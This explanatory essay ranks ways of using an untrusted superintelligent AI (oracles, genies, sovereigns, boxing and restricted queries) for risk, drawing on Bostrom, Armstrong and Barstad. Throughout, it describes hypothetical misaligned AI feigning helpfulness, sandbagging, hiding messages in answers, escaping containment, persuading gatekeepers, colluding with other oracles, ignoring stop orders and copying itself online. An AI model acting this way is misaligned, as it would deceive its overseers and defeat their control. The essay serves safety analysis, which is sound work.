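# Ranking the ways to use a superintelligent AI by risk: oracles, genies and restricted queries

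## A powerful AI that may not be trustworthy, and the choice of how to use it

A superintelligent AI is a system far better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task. Most research on the safety of such systems concerns how to build one with the right goals. A smaller literature covers the case where a developer already has the system, cannot tell whether its goals are safe, and must decide how to use it. The developer controls what information the system receives, what people ask it, what form its answers may take and what people do with them. Each combination of these choices is one *use* of the system. Some uses are far riskier than others, so one can try to rank them.

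The best-known proposal of this kind is to let the system only answer questions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name "Oracle AI" for such a system, according to *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on the online forum LessWrong. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) saw no strong reason to treat human-level intelligence as a ceiling for machines, and worried that a system above that level would have great power to direct the future by goals that might be flawed. Solving that problem in general had proved harder than people expected, so they examined the narrower plan of building an oracle and found considerable difficulties there too.

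The urgency of this problem depends on when such a system might arrive, which nobody knows. In *The Problem*, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-established and pessimistic group in the field, write that they would not rule out an AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. They expect an unprecedented catastrophe if it arrives this decade. Even people who don't share that forecast can want a plan for what to do if a developer has such a system but no way yet to check whether it is trustworthy.

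### Why helpful answers settle so little

Suppose that a developer has trained a superintelligent AI and does not understand how it works inside. Its answers look excellent. People who ask it for readable code get readable code, and its suggestions about AI safety strike experts as sensible. The developer would like to conclude that the system is *aligned*, i.e. that it pursues the goals its developers intended. But it could also be *misaligned*, pursuing some other goal, possibly while appearing helpful. ("Goal" implies no feelings here. A system's goal is whatever outcome its choices steer towards.)

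An aligned superintelligence and an unaligned one would give much the same answers. Tor Økland Barstad (2022) argues in *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?* that a superintelligence with enough information could work out what a person wants and predict which answers will look good to that person, whatever its own goals. In Barstad's example, someone asks it for the best source code it can write for an aligned AI, in a form as easy as possible to verify. The code would look very helpful, and the person would have no easy way to tell it apart from code that an aligned system would have written.

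A little probability theory shows how weak the evidence is. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a system is aligned after one has seen a good record of answers:

$$\frac{P(\text{aligned}\mid\text{good record})}{P(\text{misaligned}\mid\text{good record})}=\frac{P(\text{aligned})}{P(\text{misaligned})}\times\frac{P(\text{good record}\mid\text{aligned})}{P(\text{good record}\mid\text{misaligned})}$$

How much a year of good answers should change the developer's odds depends on the last fraction. Suppose, for illustration, that an aligned system would produce a spotless year of answers with probability 0.99 and a misaligned one with probability 0.95. The fraction is then about 1.04, and a developer who began at even odds ends the year still close to even odds. A bad record would be far more informative, but a misaligned system that can foresee the developer's reaction has good reason to avoid one.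 The argument is therefore strongest for very capable systems. A weak misaligned system would eventually misjudge what its users want to see, which would change the fraction.

Training does not obviously help. As Barstad notes in reply to a reader, developers who can see that a system's output falls short will keep adjusting the system until they can no longer see any shortcomings. For example, if they reward readable code and the code still has visible flaws, they train further. This process selects for systems that look aligned to the people judging them, and it does not filter out faults those people cannot see.

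Scott Alexander's essay *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* gives a small, harmless example of the same gap. When asked what happens if you break a mirror, a crude language model answers that the mirror is broken, while a more advanced one answers that you get seven years of bad luck. Alexander then imagines (he had not tried it) asking the advanced model directly whether the superstition is true and getting a plain no. In this story, the model had the right information all along but gave the wrong answer because its training had given it some goal other than making true statements. The example shows that a wrong answer need not come from ignorance and that a more capable model is not necessarily more truthful. It is not evidence that a superintelligence would scheme, because it involves no scheming.

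The same reader questioned the starting point, asking Barstad whether a superintelligence would look so helpful. The reader suggested that people might be so far from solving alignment that nothing it produced would seem useful or, worse, that the only thing that seemed useful would be completely wrong. Barstad partly agrees. A system might hide how capable it is by giving mediocre answers, though he thinks it would have reason not to do this so clumsily that its developers noticed. He calls the possibility of useful-looking but wrong answers a major worry, and he spends much of his series trying to deal with it.

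A broader objection comes from people who study existing systems and find them less alarming than older theory suggested. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* grants that this objection rests on empirical studies with a fairly convincing theoretical basis, while the pessimistic view is almost purely theoretical, and that ignoring such evidence looks at first like a failure of rationality. It replies that both views could be right, because one concerns today's AIs and the other a future, more general kind of system. But if today's systems reveal little about superintelligence, they can no more confirm the pessimistic view than refute it. Ranking the uses doesn't require settling this dispute, since the scenario assumes only that the developer does not know whether its AI is trustworthy.

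### Barstad's dialogue

Barstad wrote his piece as a conversation with an "imaginary friend" who doubts him throughout. In the title, he asks whether people could use an unaligned AGI (artificial general intelligence, here already superintelligent) to get an aligned one. On the series page, *AGI-assisted Alignment*, he answers "maybe".

Early on, he asks the friend to agree that some ways of using a superintelligent AI are safer than others. He illustrates this with a deliberately exaggerated contrast between a developer who gives the system internet access and one who keeps it on isolated machines, asks it only multiplication questions and lets it answer only yes or no.

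A system on the internet can send messages, run programs and deal with strangers without anyone reviewing its actions first. A contained system might be asked only whether 17 times 23 is 391, and be allowed to reply only "yes" or "no". Anyone with a pencil can check the reply, so the system would probably gain little by lying. Many uses fall between these two, and they are the ones of most practical interest.

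The friend answers "Obviously", then immediately objects that some other team will sooner or later build such a system and be less scrupulous with it. Barstad says "Sure" and returns to his scale. Uses can still differ in risk if the friend is right, but the safest use may not be the one to choose.

Barstad describes himself as a hobbyist who has been interested in superintelligence since 2009 and in AI alignment since 2014. He says that many of his ideas have appeared elsewhere and that he may be presenting old ones as new. He outlines how one might get from an unaligned system to an aligned one, but says he is not offering a detailed, watertight argument. If people carry it out faithfully, the outline is supposed to reduce the risk "not to 0%, but to way less than 50%". He gives no derivation of that figure, so it is best read as an expression of how he feels about the risk. The friend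 in the dialogue is Barstad's invention, so the friend's objections are the ones that occurred to Barstad. The friend complains that many techniques which each help a little do not add up to a safe process, and that complicated, vague proposals are hard to criticise. Barstad concedes that these are good points.

The friend also suspects him of looking for a way around the alignment problem. Barstad denies this and says he would much prefer that the first superintelligent AI be aligned from the start. He compares his project to research on geoengineering by someone who also wants to cut carbon emissions now. He thinks the work is still worth doing because developers may not have solved alignment in time, and would then do better with a plan than by improvising. He adds that if they believe they have solved it, careful use gives them another layer of assurance in case they are wrong.

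Barstad has another reason for starting with a system that is already dangerous. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects AI systems to be of real help with alignment research well before they can cause a catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field and one of its most pessimistic researchers, doubts this. Barstad finds both positions plausible, but his intuitions are closer to Yudkowsky's. If Christiano is right, weaker systems will provide much of the help, and the scenario becomes somewhat less urgent.

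### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and containment

Three of the standard names come from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and *Superintelligence 15*, a set of reading-group notes on it, gives the definitions compactly.

An *oracle* is an AI that affects the world only by answering questions. A search engine is a simple example because it returns results and leaves the user to act on them.

A *genie* carries out a command and then waits for the next one. One reader of those notes suggests industrial robots and satellite navigation as present-day examples. Industrial robots fit better, since navigation systems mostly give advice.

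A *sovereign* acts in the world on its own, possibly towards long-range goals. The same reader lists self-driving cars and automated trading systems as examples. According to the notes, an AI that held an office job and had no plans to take over the world would also count, even though the name suggests a ruler.

In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Stuart Armstrong calls superintelligent genies and sovereigns "obviously dangerous" and says oracles "appear more benign", then asks whether they really are.

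A *query-restricted oracle* is an oracle to which people may put only certain kinds of question, or which may give only certain kinds of answer. The pocket calculator is the plainest case. Bostrom uses it as an example of a narrow oracle that is already superhuman, and it will not discuss anything except arithmetic. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, mentions a more ambitious version, a system that reports whether a given theorem has a proof in set theory. (A reader there objects to the word "oracle" itself, which in the theory of computation already means a black box that instantly solves some fixed mathematical problem. The two senses are easy to confuse and have little to do with each other.)

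*Containment*, which many writers call "boxing", means keeping an AI on isolated machines so that its answers are its only intended influence on the world. A payroll computer with no network connection, from which a clerk carries printed sheets to another office, is contained in the same way. Whether an AI is contained is a separate question from whether it is an oracle, though Arbital notes that people often take for granted that an oracle is contained, and sometimes treat the study of the two as one subject. A search engine answers questions from machines connected to the internet, while a genie could carry out commands on an isolated computer, e.g. by reorganising the files on it.

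### What it means to assume containment

Any ranking that puts contained, calculator-like use at its safe end assumes that the container works. The friend in Barstad's dialogue lists ways it could fail. The system might find a flaw in the operating system and get onto the internet before anyone had asked it a question. It might have concealed its abilities during development, so that nobody thought to contain it. It might manipulate the people around it, affect their brains through what they see and hear, or exploit a physical side effect of computation, such as radio waves from the circuits. Barstad agrees with all of this. He does not argue that the container would work, but asks the friend to assume "for the time being" that the system is in its box, that its developers know how capable it is, and that it cannot break out directly. John Maxwell, who commented on the dialogue, thought this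 was the biggest difficulty in the proposal.

The assumption rules out the software flaw, the unnoticed superintelligence and presumably the radio waves. The AI could still manipulate people through its answers, because people read them. As the friend insists later in the conversation, any use of the system lets it affect the physical world, since communicating with humans is one way to do so. A contained AI has plenty of influence if its developers build whatever machine it describes. Restrictions on questions and answers therefore matter even if the box is perfect.

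The choice of use makes less difference to the risk if containment can fail. Let *p* be the chance that the system escapes and *r* the chance that its answers lead to catastrophe even if it stays inside. If escape means catastrophe, the total chance of catastrophe from this system is *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*. Suppose *r* is 1% for one use and 20% for another. With perfect containment, those are the total risks, but with a 50% chance of escape they rise to 50.5% and 60%. The cautious use is still safer, but the difference shrinks from 19 percentage points to 9.5. Even this order is guaranteed only if *p* is the same for both uses, which it may not be, because a use that requires more running time or staff gives the system more opportunities to escape. These numbers are invented, but any ranking of contained uses compares only the risks that remain if containment works, and developers have to put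 containment in place before the system becomes superintelligent.

A developer with an untrusted superintelligent AI would want to know which uses are safer than others and why, and which use is best given what other developers are doing. The safest use may not be the best one. Barstad himself suggests, in *Some comments regarding first uses of AGI outside of the digital realm*, that people might eventually use such a system to reduce the risk from less scrupulous developers, which a machine that only confirms multiplications couldn't do.

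## How uses are ranked by risk, from yes-or-no arithmetic to internet access

Barstad places internet access and yes-or-no multiplication questions at opposite ends of a scale but doesn't rank the uses in between. Ranking them requires a way to describe how two uses differ and a reason to call one riskier. Barstad doesn't give a rule for this.

### What can vary from one use to another

An AI's operators decide what to tell it. An AI that has read only a number theory textbook knows less that it could use to manipulate someone than one that has read its operators' emails. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, however, Armstrong doubts that withholding information helps much, because a superintelligent AI could deduce a great deal from any question. For example, a question in English about a protein reveals a language, some biochemistry and something the askers don't know. The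 operators also can't measure how much they have given away, because the AI would draw inferences that they would miss.

The people using the AI choose what to ask it, which determines how much harm a wrong answer could do. A wrong answer to "Is 17 × 23 = 391?" wastes a minute, while a wrong answer about the safety of a vaccine could kill people.

The range of permitted answers also affects the risk. The tightest version Armstrong considers allows only "yes", "no" and "undetermined". If the AI may instead give a probability to three significant figures, it has hundreds of possible answers and more room for a hidden message. The timing of an answer can also carry a message. *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* describes a filter that reports only whether the AI has solved a problem. For example, the filter might accept the AI's message at any time in the first ten minutes but always report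 the result after exactly ten, so that nobody outside can tell how quickly the AI succeeded.

An AI that remembers earlier questions can spread a plan over many answers. Armstrong thinks resetting the system after each run would prevent some long-term plans. Barstad similarly suggests in *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?* that if a team asks one copy of the system a question and another copy a related one, neither copy should know about the other's question.

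The number of queries matters even if every answer is a single word. Someone could ask the AI to think of a computer program, then ask "Is the first digit of its code a 1?", "Is the second?" and so on until they had the whole program. *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* describes a similar trick, which it calls very inefficient, for getting a proof from a system that reveals only whether a problem has a solution. The questioner first asks whether the AI can find a proof of length 1.

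The remaining feature is what happens to the answer, which a person may read, a program may process or a machine may carry out. These uses are hard to rank because each opens up a different kind of influence. An AI can't flatter a program, for example, but might crash it with a badly formed symbol, which wouldn't work on a person. In his comment on Barstad's dialogue, John Maxwell considered who should check that an AI's output keeps to its permitted form. If a person checks it, the AI could include something harmful to read, or code that doesn't do what it appears to do. If a program checks it, the AI could exploit a flaw in the program.

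### The inclusion rule

Suppose an AI may answer only "yes" or "no", and its operators are considering allowing "undetermined" as well. The AI could still achieve anything it could achieve with two answers, because it never has to use the third. So the change can't reduce the worst the AI could do, and it may increase it.

This suggests a general rule, which might be called the *inclusion rule*. With the same AI, use A is no riskier than use B if the AI could bring about under B everything it could bring about under A. The rule is a reconstruction of reasoning that the literature tends to leave implicit. The closest statement of it is Armstrong's claim that oracles are "strictly safer than general AIs". He grants that an oracle could talk its way out of confinement. But an AI with access to a manufacturing base would also have countless physical ways to escape, and he counts removing them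 as a definite achievement.

The rule is easy to state in symbols. Let *S*(*A*) be the set of strategies open to the AI under use *A*, treating strategies with the same consequences as the same strategy. Let *c*(*s*) be the chance that strategy *s* ends in catastrophe. The worst-case risk of the use is then

$$W(A)=\max_{s\in S(A)}c(s)$$

If *S*(*A*) is contained in *S*(*B*), then *W*(*A*) ≤ *W*(*B*), because adding members to a set can't lower its maximum. For example, suppose the AI has two strategies under use A, with risks of 0% and 0.1%, and use B adds a third with a risk of 3%. The worst-case risk rises from 0.1% to 3%. If the third strategy carried no risk, the two uses would tie.

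"Riskier" here refers to the worst an AI could do, which may differ from what a particular AI would do. For example, an AI might want a fact that it could look up harmlessly on the internet. Without internet access, it might only be able to get the fact by tricking an operator into fetching it, and the trick might do damage. This AI would be more dangerous under tighter restrictions. But a developer who can't tell what an AI wants can't tell whether restrictions would have this effect, so the worst case seems the more sensible guide.

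The rule also depends on how people respond to the AI. An AI that is allowed to explain its answers can still give a bare "yes", but operators who are used to explanations may distrust that answer, while operators who never get explanations may just obey it. If so, the AI could achieve something under the tighter use, without explanations, that it couldn't under the looser one, and the rule doesn't apply.

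Extra queries can cause the same trouble, but they may also make it harder for the AI to lie if the operators use them to test it. Armstrong suggests checking a random selection of an oracle's answers to questions that people could solve themselves given enough time.

### Pairs that the rule leaves unordered

Even without these complications, the rule orders only some pairs of uses. If four of the features (information, permitted answers, memory and number of queries) each have a strict setting and a loose one, there are 16 possible uses and 120 pairs. The rule can order 65 of these pairs, because one use is at least as loose as the other on every feature. In the other 55, each use is looser than the other on at least one feature, so the rule gives no order. Real uses are harder to compare because each feature has many settings and the questions differ.

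One of these pairs comes up in Armstrong's discussion of probability estimates. A three-figure estimate gives the AI more options than a "yes" or "no" does, which makes each answer riskier. But it may also save the operators some follow-up questions and so reduce the number of answers. Working out which arrangement is safer requires estimating how much each change matters.

A more extreme pair of uses shows that the length of an answer can be a poor guide to its risk. In one, a government asks the AI whether to launch a military strike, and the AI may answer only "yes" or "no". In the other, mathematicians ask it to prove a theorem, and it returns a proof of ten thousand lines, which a simple program checks line by line. The AI might start a war with its one-word answer, which it would struggle to do with the proof. But the proof might teach mathematicians a technique they would never have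 found, which the one-word answer can't do. Neither set of possible consequences contains the other, so the inclusion rule doesn't rank one use above the other.

Most people would still call the military question riskier, and they would probably be right, but they would be relying on what they know about wars and mathematics. Suppose the government treats the AI's answer as advice, and a "yes" raises the chance of a launch from 10% to 30%. If one launch in five leads to nuclear war, the AI can add four percentage points to the chance of nuclear war by answering "yes". The proof would be riskier only if a hostile AI had a more than 4% chance of causing a comparable disaster through ten thousand lines of checked mathematics. These numbers are made up, but the ranking depends on estimates like them.

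### A ladder of eight uses

Some typical uses can still be put in a plausible order if the other features stay roughly fixed, with the same contained AI, no memory and only a few queries. The last use abandons those limits. Barstad supplies the two ends of the order and one comparison in the middle. The other placements are inferences from how much new influence each use would give the AI.

| Use | Basis for its place | Does the inclusion rule put it above the use before it? |
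|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no multiplication | Barstad's safe end | Nothing comes before it |
| A verdict on whether a theorem is provable | Inferred | Yes, since true multiplications are theorems too |
| A full proof | Inferred | Only if a checking program issues the verdict |
| Code rewritten with a proof that its behaviour is unchanged | Inferred | No |
| Bugs pointed out without explanation | Barstad, compared with rewriting | No |
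| Free-text advice | Inferred | Yes, if readers would treat a bare pointer in the same way |
| A machine built from the AI's design | Barstad's dangerous end | Only if people also read the design as free text |
| Internet access | Barstad's dangerous end; its place above the machine is inferred | Not strictly, since nobody online may agree to build the machine |

With *yes-or-no multiplication*, the AI has almost no influence as long as people check its answers. If they relied on them without checking, e.g. in a bank's accounts, their carelessness would give the AI real influence, even though it could still answer only yes or no.

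Asking for *a verdict on a theorem* lets the AI make claims that people can't readily check. It could answer "not provable" to persuade mathematicians to abandon a promising line of work, or "provable" to send them on a decades-long search. Its influence is greater if other people act on the result, as they might if the theorem concerned the security of a widely used code. The operators can restrict this use further by having a program check the AI's proof and report only whether it is valid. The AI could then pretend to have failed, but it couldn't pretend to have succeeded unless the program had a flaw.

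*A full proof* reveals much more. Most theorems have many proofs, so the AI chooses which methods mathematicians will study, as well as how to arrange the steps and name the variables. It could hide a message in any of these choices without making a mathematical error. But requiring a proof also prevents the AI from claiming that a false statement is provable, as it could with a bare verdict, provided that the checking works. The inclusion rule therefore doesn't put full proofs above unchecked verdicts, and it would be reasonable to swap the two if false verdicts would be especially harmful. The order in the table reflects the wider range of things that the AI can put into a proof.

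The next use has the AI *rewrite a program* and prove that the new version behaves like the old one. The AI's output now runs on a computer, whereas a proof is only read. Some of the rewrites would be familiar to any programmer. In *Some comments regarding first uses of AGI outside of the digital realm*, Barstad mentions replacing *a* + *b* with *b* + *a* where both are numbers. Even small rewrites need care, because a computer adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in its usual rounded arithmetic can get slightly different totals depending on which two it adds first.

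Even if a proof shows that two programs always give the same output, the new program could take longer to run on certain inputs, use more memory or contain comments that mislead the next programmer. The proof could be extended to cover running time and memory, and the comments could be deleted. These are reasons to rank a rewritten program as riskier than a proof, although a proof that many people read might have more influence than an obscure program that runs once.

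Barstad thinks that *pointing out bugs* probably gives an AI more opportunity for mischief than rewriting code with a proof that its behaviour is unchanged, though much less than many other tasks would. The AI only points to a line of code, without explaining what is wrong with it, but people then change the program, and no proof guarantees that their change is harmless. A hostile AI could direct them away from a serious bug, or towards sound code that they will probably break when they try to fix it.

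In Barstad's dialogue with a friend, Barstad suggests that the AI might only highlight passages and show inputs that make the program misbehave, without writing any text. The friend replies that an example input can itself be text. He adds that any way of pointing out problems affects what people think about, and compares it to the way magicians direct an audience's attention. Barstad accepts this and proposes that the wider system should record which changes people made because of the AI's suggestions, and try to track what the output would have been without them. That would help people trace the damage if they noticed it, but it wouldn't stop them from making a bad change.

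*Free-text advice* lets the AI argue. It can make promises, invent reasons for urgency and adapt its case to the reader's hopes. Armstrong describes informal experiments in which Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI confined to a box, and another person played a gatekeeper who would receive $10 for keeping him there. Yudkowsky persuaded the gatekeeper to let him out in three of five games, using only conversation. Five games with a small prize are weak evidence about how trained staff would behave, but a superintelligent AI would presumably be more persuasive than Yudkowsky.

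Many possible uses fall between a silent pointer and unlimited advice. In a passage from *Superintelligence* that Barstad quotes, Bostrom suggests asking an oracle whether it can see a significant flaw in a proposed AI design and whether it can explain the flaw in twenty words or fewer. The system has less opportunity to persuade someone in twenty words than in a long conversation.

If people build a machine from the AI's design, the AI can keep influencing the world through it even after they become suspicious, whereas they can reject bad advice before acting on it. Armstrong warns of brilliant technology with undetectable "poison pills" inside. Barstad says it could be "quite risky" to follow a superintelligent AI's instructions for advanced nanotechnology, meaning machinery built on the scale of molecules. He would want the first such machines built inside an enclosure that they couldn't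 escape or copy themselves out of, with equipment ready to turn everything inside into plasma if anything unexpected happened. He would also keep the AI from learning about the enclosure so that it couldn't design the machines to get around it.

These precautions make sense for self-copying nanomachines but are unnecessary for a chair. The danger of this use depends heavily on the machine, and a simple one that engineers fully understand may be safer than a few pages of free-text advice. The table's order applies to machines too complicated for people to predict.

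*Internet access* gives the AI nearly every kind of influence at once. It can choose its own projects instead of waiting for questions, look up whatever its operators withheld and try one approach after another. It can also contact many people, each of whom sees only a small part of what it is doing. If it copies itself to other computers, its operators may no longer be able to end the experiment by switching off their own machines. Barstad groups internet access with uses in the physical world and hopes developers would take many precautions before attempting either. He doesn't say which is worse, but internet access goes last here because an online AI could try to find someone to build a machine for it, and could do many other things too.

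### How hard it is to fake the answer

So far, uses have been ranked by what an AI could do with each one. In *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?*, Barstad proposes another scale, which measures how hard it is for the AI to make people believe it has given them what they wanted when it hasn't. His example is a proof of a mathematical conjecture, which is much harder to fake than most other things because a checker can go through the steps.

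The two scales are easy to confuse because yes-or-no questions about multiplication score well on both, while free-text advice on how to govern a country scores badly on both.

When an AI is asked whether a theorem is true, the safest form of answer depends on which risk matters more. An AI that gives only a verdict has just one word with which to influence its readers, but it can easily fake that word by saying "yes" when it has no idea or knows the answer is no. A full proof is very hard to fake, but it gives the AI thousands of lines in which to influence readers. Someone who worries mostly about hidden messages might therefore prefer the verdict, while someone who worries mostly about being misled over the theorem would prefer the proof. Having a program check the proof and reveal only the verdict keeps most of both advantages, though users never see why the theorem is true.

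A genuine answer can also be dangerous because of what people can do with it. If the AI supplies a correct and fully checked method for breaking the encryption that banks rely on, anyone who gets hold of the method could empty other people's accounts. The request still counts as safe on the scale of fakery, which concerns only whether the answer is what it appears to be.

Barstad needs both scales for his plan. He wants to find requests whose answers are hard to fake, because an AI whose goals nobody trusts might still provide real help with those. In his later piece, he claims such requests exist even for a superintelligent AI, and he hopes people could use the answers to widen the range of things they can safely ask for. He also wants to keep the total risk of all the steps low, so a request whose answer is hard to fake would still be a poor choice if the genuine answer gave the AI, or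 whoever held the answer, enough power to cause a catastrophe.

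## Oracles, genies and sovereigns compared

The inclusion rule compares different uses of the same AI. Developers who haven't built their system yet can also choose what kind of system to build. An oracle, a genie and a sovereign would probably differ in their goals as well as their powers, and the rule doesn't cover differences in goals. Nick Bostrom compares the three in chapter 10 of *Superintelligence* (2014). An oracle only answers questions, a genie acts on command, and a sovereign acts without waiting for instructions, which suggests that the oracle is the safest and the sovereign the least safe. Bostrom gives good reasons for this order and several reasons to doubt it.

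### Why an oracle looks safer than a genie

Suppose a city wants a new water pump. An oracle would print a design for engineers to build. A genie would build the pump itself, so it would need robot arms, materials and some way to reach the site. Bostrom considers confining a genie to a sealed space, perhaps behind a barrier loaded with explosives that go off if breached, but he wouldn't have much confidence in this against a superintelligence with versatile tools. Even if the barrier held, the operators would gain little over using an oracle's design and building the pump themselves. That would be slower, but they could inspect the design first and keep the stronger containment that an oracle allows.

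An oracle's goal may also be easier to specify. Its developers want it to give truthful answers that don't manipulate anyone, and otherwise to affect the world as little as possible. They might require it to work only from a stored copy of the internet and to stop after a fixed number of computing steps. Bostrom warns that an oracle with the goal of being accurate across all the questions it will ever receive would have a reason to steer people towards easier ones. He suggests giving it the goal of answering one question, already loaded into its memory, and then shutting down. The operators would reset the machine before asking another.

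Even these modest goals are hard to define. Chemists once believed that burning things released a substance called phlogiston. If they had built an AI and ordered it never to release phlogiston, the order would have had no clear meaning once the AI learned about oxygen. Bostrom cites phlogiston as one of the ideas science has dropped, and worries that a superintelligence might find some of today's basic categories just as mistaken. An instruction to minimise "impact" could then lose its meaning. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Stuart Armstrong similarly warns that an AI could discover a new physics without electrons and conclude that its restrictions no longer refer to anything.

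Oracles also allow a check that wouldn't work well for systems that act. Bostrom and Armstrong both suggest putting the same question to several slightly different oracles that can't communicate. A simple program would show people the answer only if all the oracles agreed. A question usually has one true answer and many possible lies, so the true answer is the easiest one for the oracles to agree on without communicating. If three oracles each picked at random from the same ten equally useful lies, all three would tell the same lie only one time in a hundred.

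But a superintelligence wouldn't pick its lie at random. It might work out which lie the others would find most useful, especially if they were built alike. Bostrom expects the method to reduce the danger only slightly. The engineer K. Eric Drexler is more optimistic. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he calls collusion between such systems fragile and easy to disrupt. Neither has tested his view on superintelligent oracles. The check also works only if the question has one right answer. Three honest oracles asked for the best constitution for a new country might give three different replies.

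### The thin line between a genie and a sovereign

A genie that took its commands literally could be disastrous. If someone told it to rid the world of malaria, it could succeed by killing everyone who might catch the disease. Bostrom therefore wants a genie to do what its user means, as a reasonable person would understand it. He calls the ideal genie a "super-butler".

A genie that understood its user very well could predict most commands before receiving them, and Bostrom asks what anyone would gain by making it wait for them. He also imagines a sovereign whose goal is to follow the spirit of the commands people would have given if they had built a genie instead. It would guess those commands, ask when it was unsure, and behave much as the genie would.

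Bostrom thinks it is mostly an illusion that a genie is safer than a sovereign because its user can tell it to stop. Suppose a genie misunderstands a map reference and starts building a dam in the wrong valley. If it still has the goal of obeying its user, it will stop when ordered to. But if finishing the dam has become a goal in its own right, it will ignore the order, just as a sovereign would. The stop command is therefore useful for correcting misunderstandings, but it fails when the genie no longer has the goal of obeying, which is when developers most need it.

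Bostrom also considers a "genie-with-a-preview", which describes the likely results of a command and asks for confirmation before it acts. Developers could presumably give a sovereign the same feature, so it doesn't distinguish the two kinds of system. It might make either safer, although Katja Grace doubts in her reading-group notes, *Superintelligence 15*, that it would help much in the worst cases.

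She asks readers to imagine a genie that tries hard to do what its user wants but has slightly misunderstood human values. The future is too complicated to describe in a short conversation, so the genie has to choose which details to mention. It will mention a disastrous detail only if it suspects the user might object. A preview can therefore catch mistakes the genie already suspects, but probably not the ones it doesn't know about. A misaligned genie would be worse, since it could leave out such details deliberately.

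*From Superinelligence*, a set of notes on Bostrom's book, lists another option, dividing a genie's work into stages and reviewing each one. People would then judge actual results instead of a forecast. This would help with building a dam, where engineers can inspect the foundations before the wall goes up. It would help less with something that spreads by itself, because the first stage might already be irreversible.

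### How an oracle can do a genie's work

The distinction between an oracle and a genie isn't firm either. People could use a genie as an oracle by commanding it only to answer questions. They could also use an oracle as a genie by asking for the easiest way to get something done and following its instructions. Bostrom notes that an oracle could write the source code for a genie. If its operators ran that code without understanding it, they would have a genie, and containing the oracle would no longer protect them.

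Bostrom concludes that all three kinds of system could ultimately achieve the same things, but that they allow developers to take different precautions. Developers can contain an oracle and try to give it modest aims. A genie is harder to contain, but developers may still be able to limit its aims. Neither precaution suits a sovereign, because its purpose is to pursue broad objectives in the world.

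An oracle's advantage therefore depends on people remaining a barrier between its answers and the world. If engineers study every design and reject the ones they can't follow, the oracle can influence the world only through designs they understand and approve. The barrier is mostly a formality if they rush and approve designs by the hundred. Grace lists the likelihood of one kind of system turning into another as an open question.

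### Misuse by whoever holds the oracle

If containment and modest aims were all that mattered, Bostrom would rank oracles first, genies second and sovereigns last. But an oracle that works as intended still answers whoever controls it. A general who wanted to overthrow a government could ask how to do it and get a plan that worked. Bostrom thinks an oracle could give its operator a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate the world. A genie would do so even more directly.

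A well-meaning operator could also do terrible damage. Bostrom thinks a great deal would depend on which questions people asked, in what order, and how they passed on the answers. In his 2008 essay *Dreams of Friendliness*, Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly points out that politicians can launch nuclear weapons they could never have invented. He worries about people with ordinary human minds directing powers that no human could have created.

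A sovereign might avoid some of this. Its developers could design it to give no person or group special influence and to resist anyone who tries to change its goals. They might not write those goals down in full. Bostrom discusses telling a sovereign to pursue whatever is fairest and morally right, and leaving it to work out what that is. Since nobody would know the result in advance, rival groups might find it easier to agree on the plan. He compares this to the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose the rules of a society without knowing what place they will have in it.

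In a reader comment on *Superintelligence 15*, the science writer Clay Farris Naff argued that the danger of misuse counted against the oracle and in favour of some autonomy. He noted that aggressive, domineering people aren't rare and that institutions normally hold them back. He thought an AI that could refuse a command to commit genocide might be safer than one that couldn't.

An oracle could refuse some requests too. Bostrom suggests building one that won't answer if it predicts that the answer would have catastrophic consequences. The oracle would then need to forecast what people would do with its answers and have some standard for judging the results, so its goal would no longer be as simple as giving accurate answers. An operator might also be able to remove that standard.

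Bostrom has another, more tentative reason to doubt the obvious order. An oracle's goal is to give correct answers, which usually fits with what people ultimately care about but can conflict with it. Yudkowsky gives the extreme example of an oracle that fills the universe with tiny users asking tiny questions, because it can answer them quickly and with few resources. Perhaps developers would do better not to create this gap between an AI's goals and people's. Bostrom acknowledges that a sovereign with slightly wrong goals would have the same problem.

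Misuse can change the ranking. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an oracle has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe through its own faults and a 15% chance of enabling one through misuse. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.90 × 0.85, or 23.5%. A sovereign that resists misuse might have only a 2% risk of enabling a catastrophe that way. Its total risk would be 16.7%, lower than the oracle's, if its own faults carried a 15% risk, but 41.2% if they carried a 40% risk.

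A sovereign is attractive only to developers who are confident that they can give it the right goals. *From Superintelligence* notes the "great necessity of getting it right on the first try", because nobody could correct a sovereign that resisted interference. For a developer who has a finished system but doesn't know whether its goals are safe, the possibility of misuse is a reason to control who may question the oracle and to have several people approve each question, rather than to let the system act on its own.

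### "Strictly safer" or "might be safer"

Bostrom had already considered oracles in *Thinking inside the box*, the 2012 paper he wrote with Armstrong and Anders Sandberg. Its abstract concludes that an oracle "might be safer than unrestricted AI" but is still potentially dangerous. Armstrong is more confident in his own paper, where he calls oracles "strictly safer". In his conclusion he finds "strong reasons" to think the oracle approach safer, while the joint paper has only "reasons".

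The stronger wording came later, in a shorter companion piece to the joint paper, so the dates don't support the idea that the three started with the strong claim and then retreated. The joint paper came out in June 2012. Armstrong's *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* appeared in a book in 2013 and refers readers to the joint paper for a more thorough analysis. Other readers have described the verdict in terms that fall between the two papers' wordings. LessWrong's wiki, for instance, summarises the joint paper as concluding that oracles are probably safer.

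"Strictly" is right if people treat an AI the same way with or without robot arms. In that case, by the inclusion rule, removing the arms can't make its worst case any worse. But people may treat the two differently. Armstrong himself warns that an oracle could become so important to the economy that nobody would dare to switch it off. People might watch an AI with robot arms much more closely and never depend on it so heavily.

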